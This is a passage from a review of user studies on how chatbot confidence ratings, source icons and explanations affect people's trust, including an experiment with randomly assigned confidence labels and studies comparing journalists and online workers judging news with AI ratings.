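Large majorities said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or financial planning (72%), compared with 42% for role-play and games. These answers show that respondents wanted a warning, which a score or a hedge could provide. The survey included no question about whether they also wanted the reasons for low confidence.

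People may also check less than they say they do. In their fact-checking paper, Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on the AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

### Ratings attached at random

Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates or what dose of a blood-pressure drug to take. The answer was either right or wrong and appeared in one of six designs.

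| Design | What appeared with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence, with the words "Learn more" |
| Confidence bubble | The same rating in a more prominent bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Sources | Icons for the sources |
| Sources and wording | Icons, and a phrase suggesting high or low confidence |

Right and wrong answers could both come with high or low confidence, so people couldn't use the confidence rating to tell whether an answer was right. They rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

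Among people who saw a confidence rating, high confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77. The ratings were meaningless, yet they affected perceived accuracy as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, even though the wrong answers included a starting dose five times too high.

The designs produced similar results. Percentages received the lowest initial trust, slightly but significantly below plain labels and source icons, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. On several measures, the indicators did no better than no indicator.

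The design with both sources and wording came closest to giving reasons for confidence. Some people read that "plant experts agree" on watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, which is bad advice. Others read that there might be "disagreement in the math world" about a routine use of Newton's second law. People who saw this design gave the highest average rating (3.50) when asked whether they had enough information to judge the answer's accuracy. Warren and colleagues report a significant difference only from the confidence bubble (3.34), and the icons may have contributed to it. Still, invented reasons unrelated to the truth didn't make people feel less well informed.

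Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. Their willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 3.58 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. This makes sense, because a rating of how likely an answer is to be right adds nothing once the truth is known. A claims handler has to decide before she knows whether the answer is right, so this result doesn't show that indicators are useless to her.

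Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence rating and by 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues link the larger drop to people's harsh reaction to confident mistakes, and suggest that cautious ratings may be safer. But people who saw high ratings probably already trusted the chatbot more, so their trust had further to fall. Deliberately cautious ratings would also be less well calibrated and could lead a handler to check claims that didn't need it.

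Participants in the experiment viewed screenshots, so they could not open a source or tap "Learn more", and they did not have to act on any answer. The results therefore show their first impressions but not how much they would rely on the answers.

### Experts and lay users

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to 27 journalists and 406 online workers. Each person judged eight news items, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating presented as coming from an AI. The rating was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the rating, while others also saw highlighted passages or a written explanation, both prepared in advance by people.

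Journalists were right 88% of the time alone and 89% with the AI, while the online workers improved from 73% to 82%. Both groups rated the versions with explanations as more useful than the plain rating. The journalists' accuracy didn't depend on which version they saw, but each version had only eight to ten journalists, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The journalists also had little to gain from an AI less accurate than they were. When the AI was wrong, the online workers followed it more often than the journalists did. The study didn't test how either group would use reasons for doubt, because the explanations were for verdicts.

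Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, analysed what the online workers in this experiment wrote when asked what else they would like. Of those who had seen only the rating, 20.3% asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 10.0% of those who had seen highlights and 8.3% of those who had seen written explanations. This suggests some demand for explanations, though most people without one didn't ask for it. The most common request was for information about the article's source. The 2024 paper credits written explanations with improving the workers' accuracy, but *Beyond Transparency* concludes that explanations did not consistently improve performance.

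Experts and lay people both want sources, but they may use them differently. The Polish director described checking a report's methods, its dates and whether anyone had criticised it. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its format and language. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics. An explanation that quotes a precise figure from a poor source might therefore reassure a layperson but put a fact-checker on guard.

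### Wanting an explanation and using it well

Asking for an explanation in an interview is easy, but reading one takes time. One of the young interviewees said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush, as overseers with a queue of cases often are.

As with the rankings of Sun's explanations, people's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful or improves decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, people rated explanations as more helpful than a restated score, but how often they relied on the AI didn't change significantly.

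Some useful improvements are also hard to ask for. For example, metacognitive sensitivity mattered a great deal in Li and Steyvers's experiment, but someone looking at one mock-up can't tell when it is poor.

Requests are better evidence of how a person could use a reason. For example, the fact-checker who wanted to hear about retracted papers knows how to look up a scientist's record and find other data.
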